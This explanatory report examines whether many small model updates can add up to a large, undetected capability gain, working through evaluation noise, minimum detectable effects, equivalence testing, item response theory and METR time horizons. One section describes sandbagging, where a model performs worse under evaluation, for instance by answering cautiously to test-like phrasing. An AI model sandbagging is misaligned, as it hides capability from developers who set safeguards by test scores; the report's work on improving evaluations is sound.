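# Whether small capability gains can add up unnoticed when evaluations miss each one

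## The question, and the argument in five premises

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, usually by giving it a set of tasks and calculating a score, such as the share of questions it answered correctly. Companies that develop large AI models run these tests before release and use the scores to decide how strong a model's safeguards must be. They also change their models often, and many of the changes are modest. Every test has a smallest difference it can reliably detect above noise, so a small enough improvement leaves the score looking unchanged. The question is whether many such improvements can add up to a large gain in capability that no test result shows.

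### Models, updates and checkpoints

A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Training means running the model on text or tasks and adjusting the weights after each batch to improve the output. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point during training. Fine-tuning is further training of a checkpoint on a smaller, more selective set of material, such as worked solutions to programming problems. From here on, an update means one change to a model between two versions, typically a round of fine-tuning.

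The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual life of a model in four steps: train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Freezing matters most for testing. The weights stay the same while people use the model and the developer prepares the next version separately, so an evaluation result holds until the next update, when the developer evaluates again. The post warns that under continual learning the weights would change during use, making a test result more outdated with every conversation, though it adds that this has not arrived at scale for the most advanced models. Even with ordinary, separate updates, small gains can go unnoticed if the developer follows a minor update with only a quick check that cannot tell a small gain from none.

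Prompts, tools and extra fine-tuning can all raise a model's test results. Using them to draw out a model's full capability is called elicitation. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for handling dangerous capabilities, treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model could do in real use.

### Why safeguards depend on test scores

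Filters block some legitimate requests and tight security slows research, so developers reserve the strongest safeguards for models that need them. They mark the point of need with a capability threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defined this as a level of capability, specified in advance, at which the existing safeguards would leave a meaningfully higher risk. One of its thresholds was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model at that level needed stronger protection against misuse and theft of its weights. OpenAI's framework has two levels. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

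The harms in question have mostly never happened, so tests before release have to stand in for experience in showing where these levels lie. OpenAI starts with automated evaluations, each with an "indicative threshold", a score chosen beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached the capability threshold. Slower investigations, such as probing by human experts or laboratory studies, can follow. If no automated score reaches its indicative threshold, the company's internal Safety Advisory Group may recommend no further action, so a gain that the evaluations missed could go without further investigation.

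Evaluation results can change how a company trains its models. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that internal evaluations of Astra, then an upcoming model, indicated significant advances in coding and cybersecurity. Based on these evaluations and expert assessments, the company concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited this evidence and a separate security incident as grounds for tighter monitoring and containment throughout training. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). The gain in this case was large enough to show within days.

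The practice is widespread. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have adopted frameworks like Anthropic's since the first version in September 2023, and traces the frameworks' influence on California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. But scores are never the whole basis of a decision. OpenAI's framework also calls for holistic judgement, and Anthropic (2026) conceded in February that ruling out a threshold for automated AI research had come to require more subjective assessments than it would like.

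### The argument

The case for worrying about unnoticed accumulation rests on five premises:

1. Every capability evaluation has a finite resolution, that is, a smallest difference in capability that it can reliably tell from noise.
2. Many updates change capability by less than that.
3. The effects of these updates add up in one direction.
4. No comparison that anyone actually makes spans enough updates to exceed the resolution.
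5. The sum is large enough to matter.

If all five hold, a change that matters takes place and no evaluation records it. A little notation makes the structure plain. Let c₀ be the true capability of the starting version, cₙ its capability after n updates, and d₁, d₂, … dₙ the effects of the single updates. The cumulative gain is then

cₙ − c₀ = d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ.

Here r is the resolution and L is the gain that would call for stronger safeguards. Under premise 2, most of the d's are smaller than r, and under premise 3, their sum grows with n. Under premise 4, every pair of versions that somebody compares differs by less than r, and under premise 5, the whole sum reaches L.

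The argument doesn't require a faulty test or a careless tester, but it does require that nobody compares the first and last versions with an adequate test. If L is larger than r, a single comparison of version n with version 0 makes premise 4 false, and the gain will very probably show. If L is smaller than r, the test was too coarse from the start, and a single update could do the harm that the argument attributes to many.

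The conclusion needs all five premises, so good evidence for four of them is not enough to establish it. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the conclusion would have about a 33% chance. The premises are not independent, because a finer test weakens both premise 2 and premise 4. This is another reason to examine what would make each one false.

Premise 1 is the hardest to deny. A test contains a limited number of tasks, and a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, measured that variation on a large scale. They studied software that rewrites the prompts, instructions and notes around a model and keeps whatever scores higher, without changing the model's weights. Repeated evaluations of the same material gave scores with a standard deviation of 1.0 to 3.7 percentage points on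 three benchmarks, and of up to 4.5 points on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The premise would be strictly false only for a noiseless test with unlimited tasks, but it matters little in practice if a test's resolution is fine enough to detect almost every update.

Whether each update is too small for evaluations to detect depends on how a developer divides up its work. Premise 2 is false if capability arrives in a few big steps, such as with each newly trained base model, and one such step in a series is enough to show up in the evaluation record. The pace of releases, however, supports the premise. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it could develop and deploy better models more often than ever, and if yearly progress stays the same, more releases mean less progress in each. Zeng and colleagues collected 171 results from nine papers in their field and found that the proposed method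 led its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points. They calculate that detecting a lead of that size takes between 5 and 23 independent runs per method, depending on the benchmark. These gaps are between rival methods, so they are only indirect evidence about successive versions of a commercial model, but they show that improvements of a few points can be hard to confirm.

Premise 3 looks the most open to challenge. It fails if an update improves one ability at the expense of another, if later updates undo earlier ones, or if the gains shrink towards zero. Zeng and colleagues give an example of small gains that did not add up. They took 16 runs of two methods on Terminal-Bench and retested every intermediate product. The runs' own scores showed gains of 6.9 to 9.0 points, but the retests put the true change between a gain of 0.4 and a loss of 3.2. The selection step caused the problem.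 In a separate experiment, choosing by score picked the better of two candidates 49.7% of the time, about the same as chance. A developer who relies only on a test too coarse to detect small gains therefore can't use it to accumulate them.

Fine-tuning, by contrast, adjusts the weights according to its own signal, computed over many examples, whether or not any evaluation detects the result. General improvement may also strengthen a dangerous skill that nobody selected for. Zeng and colleagues restrict their findings to frozen weights for a related reason, noting that methods that change the weights may face different limits. Their result therefore shows that premise 3 can fail, but leaves open how often it holds for the updates developers ship.

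Premise 4 is about what developers do, and a developer can make it false by testing the current version against a sufficiently old one. The published policies partly do this. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic compared each model with the last one that had been comprehensively assessed, which need not be its immediate predecessor. The policy required a new assessment after a fourfold rise in "effective compute" (a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms), or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. The second condition addresses accumulation directly, and Anthropic expressed it in calendar time because it had no metric for the effect. A model that met neither condition needed no further testing.

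Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) promises a risk report on all publicly deployed models every three to six months. A newly released model gets a separate analysis in between only if the company judges it significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. OpenAI's framework of 2025 covers any deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that its existing safeguards do not address. For incremental updates the wording is looser: they fall under it when they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". A model fine-tuned from one below the High level ordinarily needs no additional measures, unless there is reason to believe in a significant increase. The framework does not specify the version from which to count that increase. Counted from the last one,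 a long series of small steps could pass; counted from the last one that had a full assessment, it probably could not. (By August 2026 OpenAI was preparing a new version, as eWeek reported.)

The remaining issue is the size of the sum. Percentage points on a test do not measure harm, and the same rise in score may be trivial in one domain and decisive in another. Musheno, in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, calls a capability dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". By that standard, premise 5 is false if the gain is in a harmless skill, or if the starting version was so far below the threshold that the model is still below it after the whole series. Developers try to secure the second condition by keeping a safety margin between the level that raises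 an alarm and the level that would be dangerous. How much margin they have is uncertain. The first version of Anthropic's policy mentioned a buffer of sixfold scaling, but in an October 2024 review of its first year under that policy, Anthropic reported that its techniques could not confidently predict such a buffer.

### Too small to see, not looked for, or hidden

The complaint that evaluations missed a gain can mean several things, and they call for different remedies.

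A capability gain may be too small to distinguish from noise when the developer tests the versions before and after an update. Using more tasks, repeating each one more times or comparing versions that are more updates apart would help detect such gains.

A gain can also go unnoticed because no one runs an existing test that could detect it in time, or on the right pair of versions. Fixing this requires changing when tests are run and which versions are compared, and a larger test would not help.

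A model may also hide the gain by performing worse in the test than it would in use. OpenAI calls this sandbagging and defines it as both an ability and a propensity to respond to evaluations in a way that diverges significantly from performance under real conditions. Sandbagging can occur without anything like a plan. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative post gives the hypothetical example of a model that learns to respond more cautiously whenever it encounters the formal phrasing and systematic probing typical of tests. Adding more questions does not fix this, because each one carries the same distortion. OpenAI's approach is to use elicitation that overcomes the effect or, if that fails, to replace the score with a conservative upper bound.

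The five premises combine two ways of missing a capability gain. Each step is too small for an evaluation to detect, and the total is large enough to detect but nobody measures it. The premises treat every score as a noisy but undistorted measure of what the model can do. The argument does not depend on deliberate or learned underperformance, which is a separate problem with its own literature.

### A running example

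The calculations use one invented case. A model starts with a success rate of 38% on a test of 200 questions. Its developer then makes twelve updates, each adding 2 percentage points.

These figures are true success rates, meaning the share of questions the model would answer correctly over an unlimited number of fresh questions of the same kind. The score from any one run of the 200 questions varies around that rate. The starting rate is well away from the floor, where a model fails nearly every question, and the ceiling, where it passes nearly every one. In those ranges, the score hardly changes when capability does.

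All twelve steps in the example have the same size and direction, so it assumes premise 3 and is not evidence that real updates behave this way. It also doesn't address premise 5, because the test has no capability threshold. It can show whether a single 2-point step is detectable on 200 questions, and how many steps a comparison must span before the gain is detectable.

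## The smallest difference an evaluation can register

Premise 1 is that every evaluation has a smallest difference it can reliably detect, and premise 2 is that most updates fall below it. For a test that marks answers right or wrong, this difference depends on how noisy the scores are and on the error rate the tester accepts, both of which are easy to quantify.

### The noise in a score

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary pool. The true success rate is the rate on the whole pool, and the standard error is how far a score typically differs from that rate by chance.

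Let p be the success rate on the pool. Each answer scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so it differs from p by 1 − p with probability p, and by p with probability 1 − p. The variance, or average squared deviation, is therefore

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

Averaging over n independent questions divides the variance by n. The standard error is the square root of the result:

SE(score) = √(p(1 − p)/n).

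With p = 0.5 and n = 200 this comes to 3.5 percentage points, and about 95% of scores will land between 43% and 57%. The figure hardly moves in the middle of the scale. At the running example's starting rate of 38% it is 3.4 points. (It shrinks only near the floor and the ceiling.)

To see whether an update changed anything, a developer subtracts one score from another, and both are noisy. If the two versions answered separate sets of questions, the variances add:

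SE(difference) = √(SE(score A)² + SE(score B)²).

Two scores with standard errors of 3.5 points give a difference with a standard error of 5.0.

### From noise to a minimum detectable effect

Suppose the developer wants a false alarm no more than 5% of the time when nothing has changed. Then any observed difference smaller than 1.96 standard errors has to count as noise. On the 200-question test that line lies at 9.8 points. A true gain of exactly 9.8 points would cross it only half the time, since chance pushes the observed difference down as often as up. To cross it 80% of the time, the true gain must be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Hence

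minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE(difference) ≈ 2.8 × SE(difference),

which is 14 points here. A single update in the running example adds 2, so it takes seven of them to reach 14.

A 2-point gain is only 0.4 standard errors. The observed difference will exceed +9.8 points about 5.9% of the time and fall below −9.8 about 0.9% of the time, so the developer will flag the update in roughly 7% of cases, compared with 5% for an update that had no effect. Even these flags are misleading, because each requires an observed change nearly five times the true one, and about 13% of them indicate a loss.

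The same calculation for other test sizes, with success rates near 50%, separate questions for each version and all errors in percentage points, gives:

| Questions per version | SE of one score | SE of a difference | Minimum detectable effect | Chance of flagging a 2-point change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 | 7.1 | 19.8 | 6% |
| 200 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 14.0 | 7% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 6.3 | 15% |
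| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 81% |

Halving the minimum detectable effect takes four times as many questions. A developer who only cares about gains can use a one-sided test, which lowers the significance threshold to 1.64 standard errors and the minimum detectable effect from 14 points to 12.4.

Published tests often fall in the upper half of this table. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examines eight test suites that measure how often a model responds unsafely. If one model responds unsafely 1% of the time and another 0.5%, the probability of detecting the difference ranges from 14.9% on a suite of 250 prompts to 59.3% on one of 2,100. Raising that probability to 80% takes about 4,670 prompts per model.

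The same work distinguishes this task from the easier one of showing that a single model stays below a limit. A 200-question test can distinguish a score of 38% from one of 70%, but not from one of 40%. If a developer's alarm level were 70%, the test would be precise enough to decide whether the model was below it, even though it would give almost no information about the latest update.

### What sharpens the resolution

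More questions always help, but they are the expensive way. If both versions take the same test, the developer can compare them question by question at no extra cost. Many questions are easy for both versions or too hard for both, and these contribute nothing to the difference. What remains is the share of questions on which one version is right and the other wrong. Call that share ρ. On any one question the difference is +1, 0 or −1, and its variance is at most ρ. From this Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, obtain a conservative formula:

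minimum detectable effect ≤ 2.8 × √(ρ/n).

Two unrelated models that each get half the questions right will disagree on half of them, so ρ = 0.5, and with n = 200 the formula gives the same 14 points as before. Two closely related versions may disagree on only 10%. In that case, 200 questions are enough to detect a 6.3-point difference, and detecting a 2-point update takes about 2,000 questions instead of 10,000.

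In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) compared language models with compressed copies, which store some of their numbers in fewer bits so that they take less computing power to run. Most copies disagreed with the original on 3% to 13% of questions. At a typical 10%, a tester who ignores the fact that both models answered the same questions overestimates the standard error of the difference by a factor of about 2.2. By pairing the answers to 25,282 questions, Kübler and colleagues detected a drop of 0.79 points with a p-value of about 0.00002, meaning that chance alone would produce a drop at least that large about twice in 100,000 tries. They also report detecting a drop of 0.3 points on about 20,000 questions. The evidence for the smaller drop is weaker, because the smallest of three p-values was 0.025, and flagging a model when any of the three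 falls below 0.05 raises the false-alarm rate.

So premise 1 is true of every test, but a determined tester can detect differences well below one point. How well the method works for capability gains depends on ρ. Further training could easily change more answers than compression does, which would reduce the method's advantage.

Kübler and colleagues also suggest removing questions whose result is the same for both versions of a model, since running them takes compute but gives no information about the difference. They ran one model ten times on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning, and found 5,604 questions on which its result never varied. Removing these kept 2,116 of the 2,472 disagreements with a compressed copy, so the method works well for finding a degradation. A developer looking for gains, however, should keep the questions a model always fails,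 because a more capable successor might start to get them right.

Repeated sampling reduces a different source of noise, the variation in a model's answers to the same question. Miller splits the variance into one part from the choice of questions and another from the inconsistency of the answers. Averaging K attempts per question divides the second part by K and leaves the first unchanged. In an example where the questions' success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the first part is 1/12 and the second is 1/6. Four attempts per question then halve the total variance, and no number of attempts can remove more than two-thirds of it.

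For two models on the same n questions, Miller's formula is

minimum detectable effect = 2.8 × √((ω² + σ²_A/K + σ²_B/K)/n),

where σ²_A and σ²_B are the average variances due to inconsistency, and ω² measures how unevenly the gap between the models' success probabilities varies across questions. The worked example has 198 questions, σ² = 1/6 for each model and ω² = 1/9. Going from one attempt per question to ten lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. (Miller takes the 1/9 from a correlation of 0.5 between the models, which actually gives 1/12. The figures would then be 12.9 and 6.8.) Unlimited attempts would only bring it to about 6.6 points, because ω² stays.

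Two successive versions of one model should resemble each other far more than the models in this example. Take the running example's 200 questions with the same spread of difficulty, and suppose the update raises every success probability by about the same amount, so that ω² is close to zero. The formula then gives a minimum detectable effect of 11.4 points with one attempt per question, 3.6 with ten and 2.0 with thirty-three. With 6,600 answers per version, the developer could detect a single 2-point gain without writing any new questions. If the update instead raises some success probabilities and lowers others, so that the changes have a standard deviation of 10 points, the minimum detectable effect on this set is 2.8 points with thirty-three attempts per question and 2.0 even with unlimited attempts.

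Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to get rid of the inconsistency. On a true-or-false question, a model that was right 60% of the time becomes always right, and one that was right 40% of the time becomes always wrong. In Miller's example, this triples the part of the variance that resampling cannot reduce. Lowering the temperature also means testing the model in a setting that its users may not have.

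### What blurs it

The figures so far apply only to tests whose questions are independent. Many tests contain groups of related questions, such as several about a single passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. Such a group provides less information than the same number of independent questions. Miller measured the effect on real scores from Anthropic's models. Allowing for groups multiplied the standard error by 1.1 on RACE-H, a reading test, by 1.9 on MGSM, which contains 250 school mathematics problems, each in several languages, and by 3 on DROP, another reading test. If the running example's questions came in groups that doubled the standard error, the 200 questions would provide only as much information as 50 independent ones, and the minimum detectable effect would be 28 points, more than the total gain from all twelve updates.

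Scores on agent tests, in which a model works through a task in many steps using tools, vary considerably from run to run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports on 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The same system's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. Even at temperature 0, which turns off the randomness in word choice, the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points, because small differences early in an attempt grow into different solution strategies. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points per run, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 2.1 points, so run-to-run variation alone puts the minimum detectable effect near 6 points.

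*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reports a lead that nearly disappeared with more runs. In a single run on five coding tasks, one configuration of an agent scored 0.054 higher than another on a scale from 0 to 1. After three runs per configuration, the lead was 0.0035, with a confidence interval that included zero. Most of the original lead came from one task, where a difference of 0.300 fell to zero when the task was repeated.

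A grader that mislabels 10% of answers at random, right and wrong alike, shrinks every true difference by a fifth. A 2-point gain then shows up as 1.6 points, and detecting it takes over 50% more questions. A grader with a constant bias does less damage, as long as the same one marks both versions. If the grading changes between versions, the score can change even when the model doesn't. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the rule that software uses to extract the final answer from a model's text, and one unchanged model's score on GSM8K, another set of school mathematics problems, rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

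Prompts and surrounding software can shift scores in the same way. Zhuang and colleagues tried three prompt templates on a standard knowledge test and found ranges of 2 to 10 points, though with only 50 questions per template some of that must be noise. Jarmak cites a larger study of 53 tasks, in which changing the format without changing the meaning produced a median spread of 7.5 points. Agents' scores also depend on the machine they run on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a 6-point difference on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the setups with the most and the least computing resources. Sometimes the set of questions changes too. OpenAI ran only 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 problems for o3 and o4-mini because of infrastructure difficulties, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

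These shifts make accumulated gains harder to detect than ordinary noise does, because adding questions to the evaluation does not reduce them. If a developer moves to a less well-equipped test setup between two versions and the score drops 6 points as a result, the drop cancels out three 2-point gains. A better-equipped setup could equally raise the score when the model has not improved. Keeping the prompt, the grader and the machine fixed removes most of the problem between one version and the next, but this is harder to keep up over years.

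### Why "no significant difference" proves little

A developer who tests before and after an update on 200 questions and finds no significant difference has learned very little. The test gives this result 93% of the time after a 2-point gain and nearly half the time after a 10-point gain. Reporting a confidence interval helps to avoid mistaking the result for evidence of no change. An observed gain of 3 points, for example, has a 95% interval from about −7 to +13, which is compatible with a loss and also with six 2-point gains added together.

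*Memory Canonicalization* (2026), a pilot study of drift in language models' stored memories, handles a nonsignificant result well. With 172 cases, it found a difference of 0.009 on its measure, which was far from significant. The minimum detectable effect, calculated as 2.8 times the standard error, was about 0.033, three to four times the observed difference. The study concluded that its result was at least as consistent with a true effect too small to detect as with no effect, and that telling them apart would take 10 to 15 times as many cases.

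Someone who wants to claim that an update changed nothing important needs an equivalence test. The tester first states a margin, the largest difference that would not matter, and then tries to show that the true difference lies inside it. The usual procedure uses two one-sided tests, one to reject the possibility that the model got worse by the margin or more, and one to reject the possibility that it got better by the margin or more. With a 5% error rate for each, both succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference fits inside the margin. The burden of proof is now on whoever claims no change, so a small and noisy evaluation can't support that claim, even though it makes "no change" an easy result to report from an ordinary significance test. On the running example's 200 questions, the 90% interval extends 8.2 points to either side of the estimate, so the developer could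 never show that the difference is within a margin narrower than that.

Singh audited how far public claims of equivalence meet this standard. Publishers of compressed models often say that the compressed version performs as well as the original. Singh fixed the audit's protocol in July 2026, before calculating any result, and collected every claim that met its criteria from seven papers on compression methods, seven official model pages or blogs and three documents from software vendors. One of the 17 claims dropped out because the recorded quotation did not appear in its source. Of the remaining 16:

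- None stated a margin in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and six gave a measured result.
- None released question-by-question results for the tasks on which the claim rested, although three did so for other tasks.
- Five could not support a numerical assessment, in most cases because the source left out something basic such as the number of questions.
- Of the other eleven, ten had enough questions for a margin of 2 points by Singh's planning formula. One fell short, with 1,838 questions against a requirement of 2,010.

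The sources did not report how often the two models disagreed, so Singh estimated this from other comparisons. With a slightly lower estimate, the eleventh claim would have passed too. The planning formula, however, looks generous. It is meant to give an 80% chance of certifying two truly equal models, but the estimated difference has to stay inside the margin on both sides, so the actual chance is about 60%. Reaching 80% takes roughly 1.4 times as many questions. Singh does not call any of the claims false and warns against generalizing the counts to the whole field. Most of these evaluations were at least near the right size, but they lacked a stated margin and the data others would need to check them.

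Equivalence testing is also limited when applied to a series of updates, because the margins add up. A developer who certifies each of twelve updates as equivalent within 2 points has shown only that the total change is at most 24 points, which is the whole gain in the running example.

### How small real changes are

Whether premise 2 holds depends on both the changes developers make and the tests they use. The best measurements concern compression. Kübler and colleagues tested thirteen altered models, and overall accuracy moved by less than 1 point in ten of them. Singh collected 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original, each on one task. The results were inconclusive for 69% of the 1,398 older comparisons and 78% of the 309 newer ones, meaning that the data established neither a difference nor equivalence within 2 points. The newer methods change the models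 less, but the tests have not grown enough to detect the smaller differences.

The people who made these changes hoped they would have no effect, so the changes are not a fair sample of updates meant to improve a model. There is less evidence about those updates. Zeng and colleagues found a median lead of 3.4 points between rival methods, which would be undetectable on 200 separate questions but detectable on 2,000 paired questions with 10% disagreement. Whether Premise 2 is true therefore depends on both the update and the test, and for steps of 2 or 3 points a developer can make it false by using a better test.

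Even a large developer may not have such a test running where it is needed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs in the systems that run its Claude models, which made their answers worse between August and early September 2025. One bug sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the third could make a model overlook the most probable next word. Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, as the complaints became more frequent and persistent.

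The company gives several reasons for the delay. Its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", in part because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. It had also relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. The symptoms differed between platforms, privacy rules limited what engineers could look at, and nobody had a clear way to connect the complaints to particular system changes.

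The first bug was hard to see because it affected so few requests at first. According to the published figures, it touched about 0.8% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August. Even if all of them had failed, the average success rate would have dropped by no more than 0.8 percentage points, which is less than a test with 10,000 separate questions per version can reliably detect. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the share was 16%. A modest test could have found a drop of that size, but only if its questions had passed through the same servers as the users' requests. Anthropic plans to address both problems with more sensitive evaluations and continuous testing on the systems that serve the public.

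Users complained about this loss of quality, which helped Anthropic find and isolate the bugs. A slow gain in a dangerous skill would probably not prompt such complaints.

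## Benchmark granularity: what a score cannot show

The running example starts near the middle of the scale, so its score responds well to a gain in ability. A different test might not respond as well to the same gain. A test's resolution depends on how hard its tasks are for the model taking it, so a test can lose resolution as models improve, even if its questions stay the same.

### Ability, difficulty and information

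Item response theory, a branch of statistics that psychologists developed for school and aptitude tests, makes this precise. Its simplest version gives each test-taker an ability θ and each task a difficulty b, both on the same scale. The chance of success depends only on the gap between them:

P = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − b)).

A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. If its ability is two units higher it succeeds 88% of the time, and at four units higher, 98%. (Fuller versions add a number for how sharply each task separates strong test-takers from weak ones.)

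How much a task reveals about ability depends on two things: how steeply the chance of success rises with ability, and how noisy a single answer is. The slope of the curve is P(1 − P), and so is the variance of one answer. Statisticians define the information in an answer as the squared slope divided by the variance, which again gives P(1 − P). Adding this up over all the tasks gives the precision of the whole test:

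SE(θ) = 1/√(sum of P(1 − P) over the tasks).

A task at exactly the model's level has an information value of 0.25. A task four units too hard or too easy has a value of about 0.018, so it takes about 14 of them to provide as much information as one well-matched task.

On this scale, the first update in the running example, from 38% to 40%, adds 0.084 units, and the twelve updates together add 0.98. If the developer had used a much harder test of 200 questions, on which the model started at 2%, the same total gain in ability would have raised the score only to 5.2%. A comparison of the first and last versions would detect that change about 40% of the time, compared with more than 99% on the original test. Near the ceiling, the same gain would raise a score only from 94.8% to 98%, which is just as hard to detect.

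These figures apply to tests whose questions are all equally difficult. Most real tests mix easy and hard questions, which weakens the effect because some questions are always near the model's level. But if only 20 of 200 questions are near that level, the other 180 add little information.

### METR's time horizon and its ceiling

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their ability in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time humans typically take on tasks that a model completes half the time. The first version of that paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), described the method as "inspired by human psychometric studies". The method is closely related to item response theory, with the logarithm of the human time taking the place of difficulty.

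METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task, most of them in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and averages the times of the successful attempts. (Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.) It then runs the model six times on every task and fits a curve for the chance of success:

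P = 1/(1 + e^−a(log h − log t)).

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and a is the steepness of the curve. The horizon h is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures how hard a task the model can manage, not how long the model works.

The time a task takes people is an imperfect guide to how difficult it is for a model. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, so it should have succeeded about half the time on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. METR found that it always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Only the mixed third is close to the limit of the model's ability, so the tasks reveal much less about small gains than the human times suggest.

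METR's tasks became too easy for the best models in early 2026, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, described the set as nearly saturated. METR, where Cotra works, had estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is about 12 times the lower, or more than three doublings. That is about two years of progress at the long-run rate of one doubling every seven months, and more than a year even if the doubling time had fallen to four months.

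The interval is so wide because METR had few very long tasks. When a model passes most of the shorter ones, the estimate of the task length at which it succeeds half the time depends on a few results from the longest tasks, or on extrapolation if no tasks are long enough. Cotra adds that METR more often had to guess the human times for long tasks rather than measure them. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In June, it published three incompatible values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and did not consider them robust.

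A larger set of tasks had been in use since January. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on it, and most of the new values fell within the old confidence intervals, so the earlier measurements largely held. But the next models reached the new ceiling after only a few months.

Even below the ceiling, equal steps on METR's scale need not be equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans need. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the AI systems than tasks that take about 2 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to move its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A series of equal updates would raise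 the measured horizon quickly in the first range and slowly in the second.

The human times also add uncertainty. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) accounts for failed human attempts and for tasks with few or no successful ones. Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals for the horizons by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that affects all models alike mostly cancels out when models are compared. Such errors are therefore less of a problem for detecting growth than for a developer whose capability threshold is a fixed number of hours.

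Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, evaluate public models on capabilities relevant to speeding up AI research, and conclude that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer than the original ones. In one of these tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. The longer tasks make it possible to measure more capable models, but a task on which no model produces anything useful can hide improvement. If the graders record only whether a design is useful, the next model could produce considerably better designs and still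 score zero.

### When a long task is scored all or nothing

A dangerous task often consists of many steps that must all succeed. If a model completes each step with probability q, independently of the others, it finishes a task of k steps with probability qᵏ. Small improvements in q then have a large effect on the chance of finishing. With 32 steps, raising q from 95% to 99% increases that chance from 19.4% to 72.5%.

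Suppose a developer tests only single steps, with 200 questions for each version. The last column below gives the chance that a comparison with the 95% version shows a significant difference:

| Reliability of one step | Chance of finishing all 32 steps | Chance of detecting the change from 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19.4% | – |
| 96% | 27.1% | 8% |
| 97% | 37.7% | 18% |
| 98% | 52.4% | 37% |
| 99% | 72.5% | 66% |

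If four updates each add one point to the benchmark score, the developer has only a small chance of detecting the first gain, and even a comparison across all four updates misses the change about one time in three. Over those four updates, the model goes from usually failing the long task to usually finishing it, with its success rate rising 53 points while the benchmark score rises 4. This is the clearest case for premise 5, that a sum of small gains can be large enough to matter.

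The long task and the single-step questions need a similar amount of work to detect the gain. Detecting the rise from 19.4% to 72.5% on the long task with 80% probability takes about 10 full attempts per version, or up to 320 steps. Detecting the same improvement with single-step questions takes about 280 questions per version. However, the gain looks trivial in the single-step score unless the reader calculates its effect on a long task.

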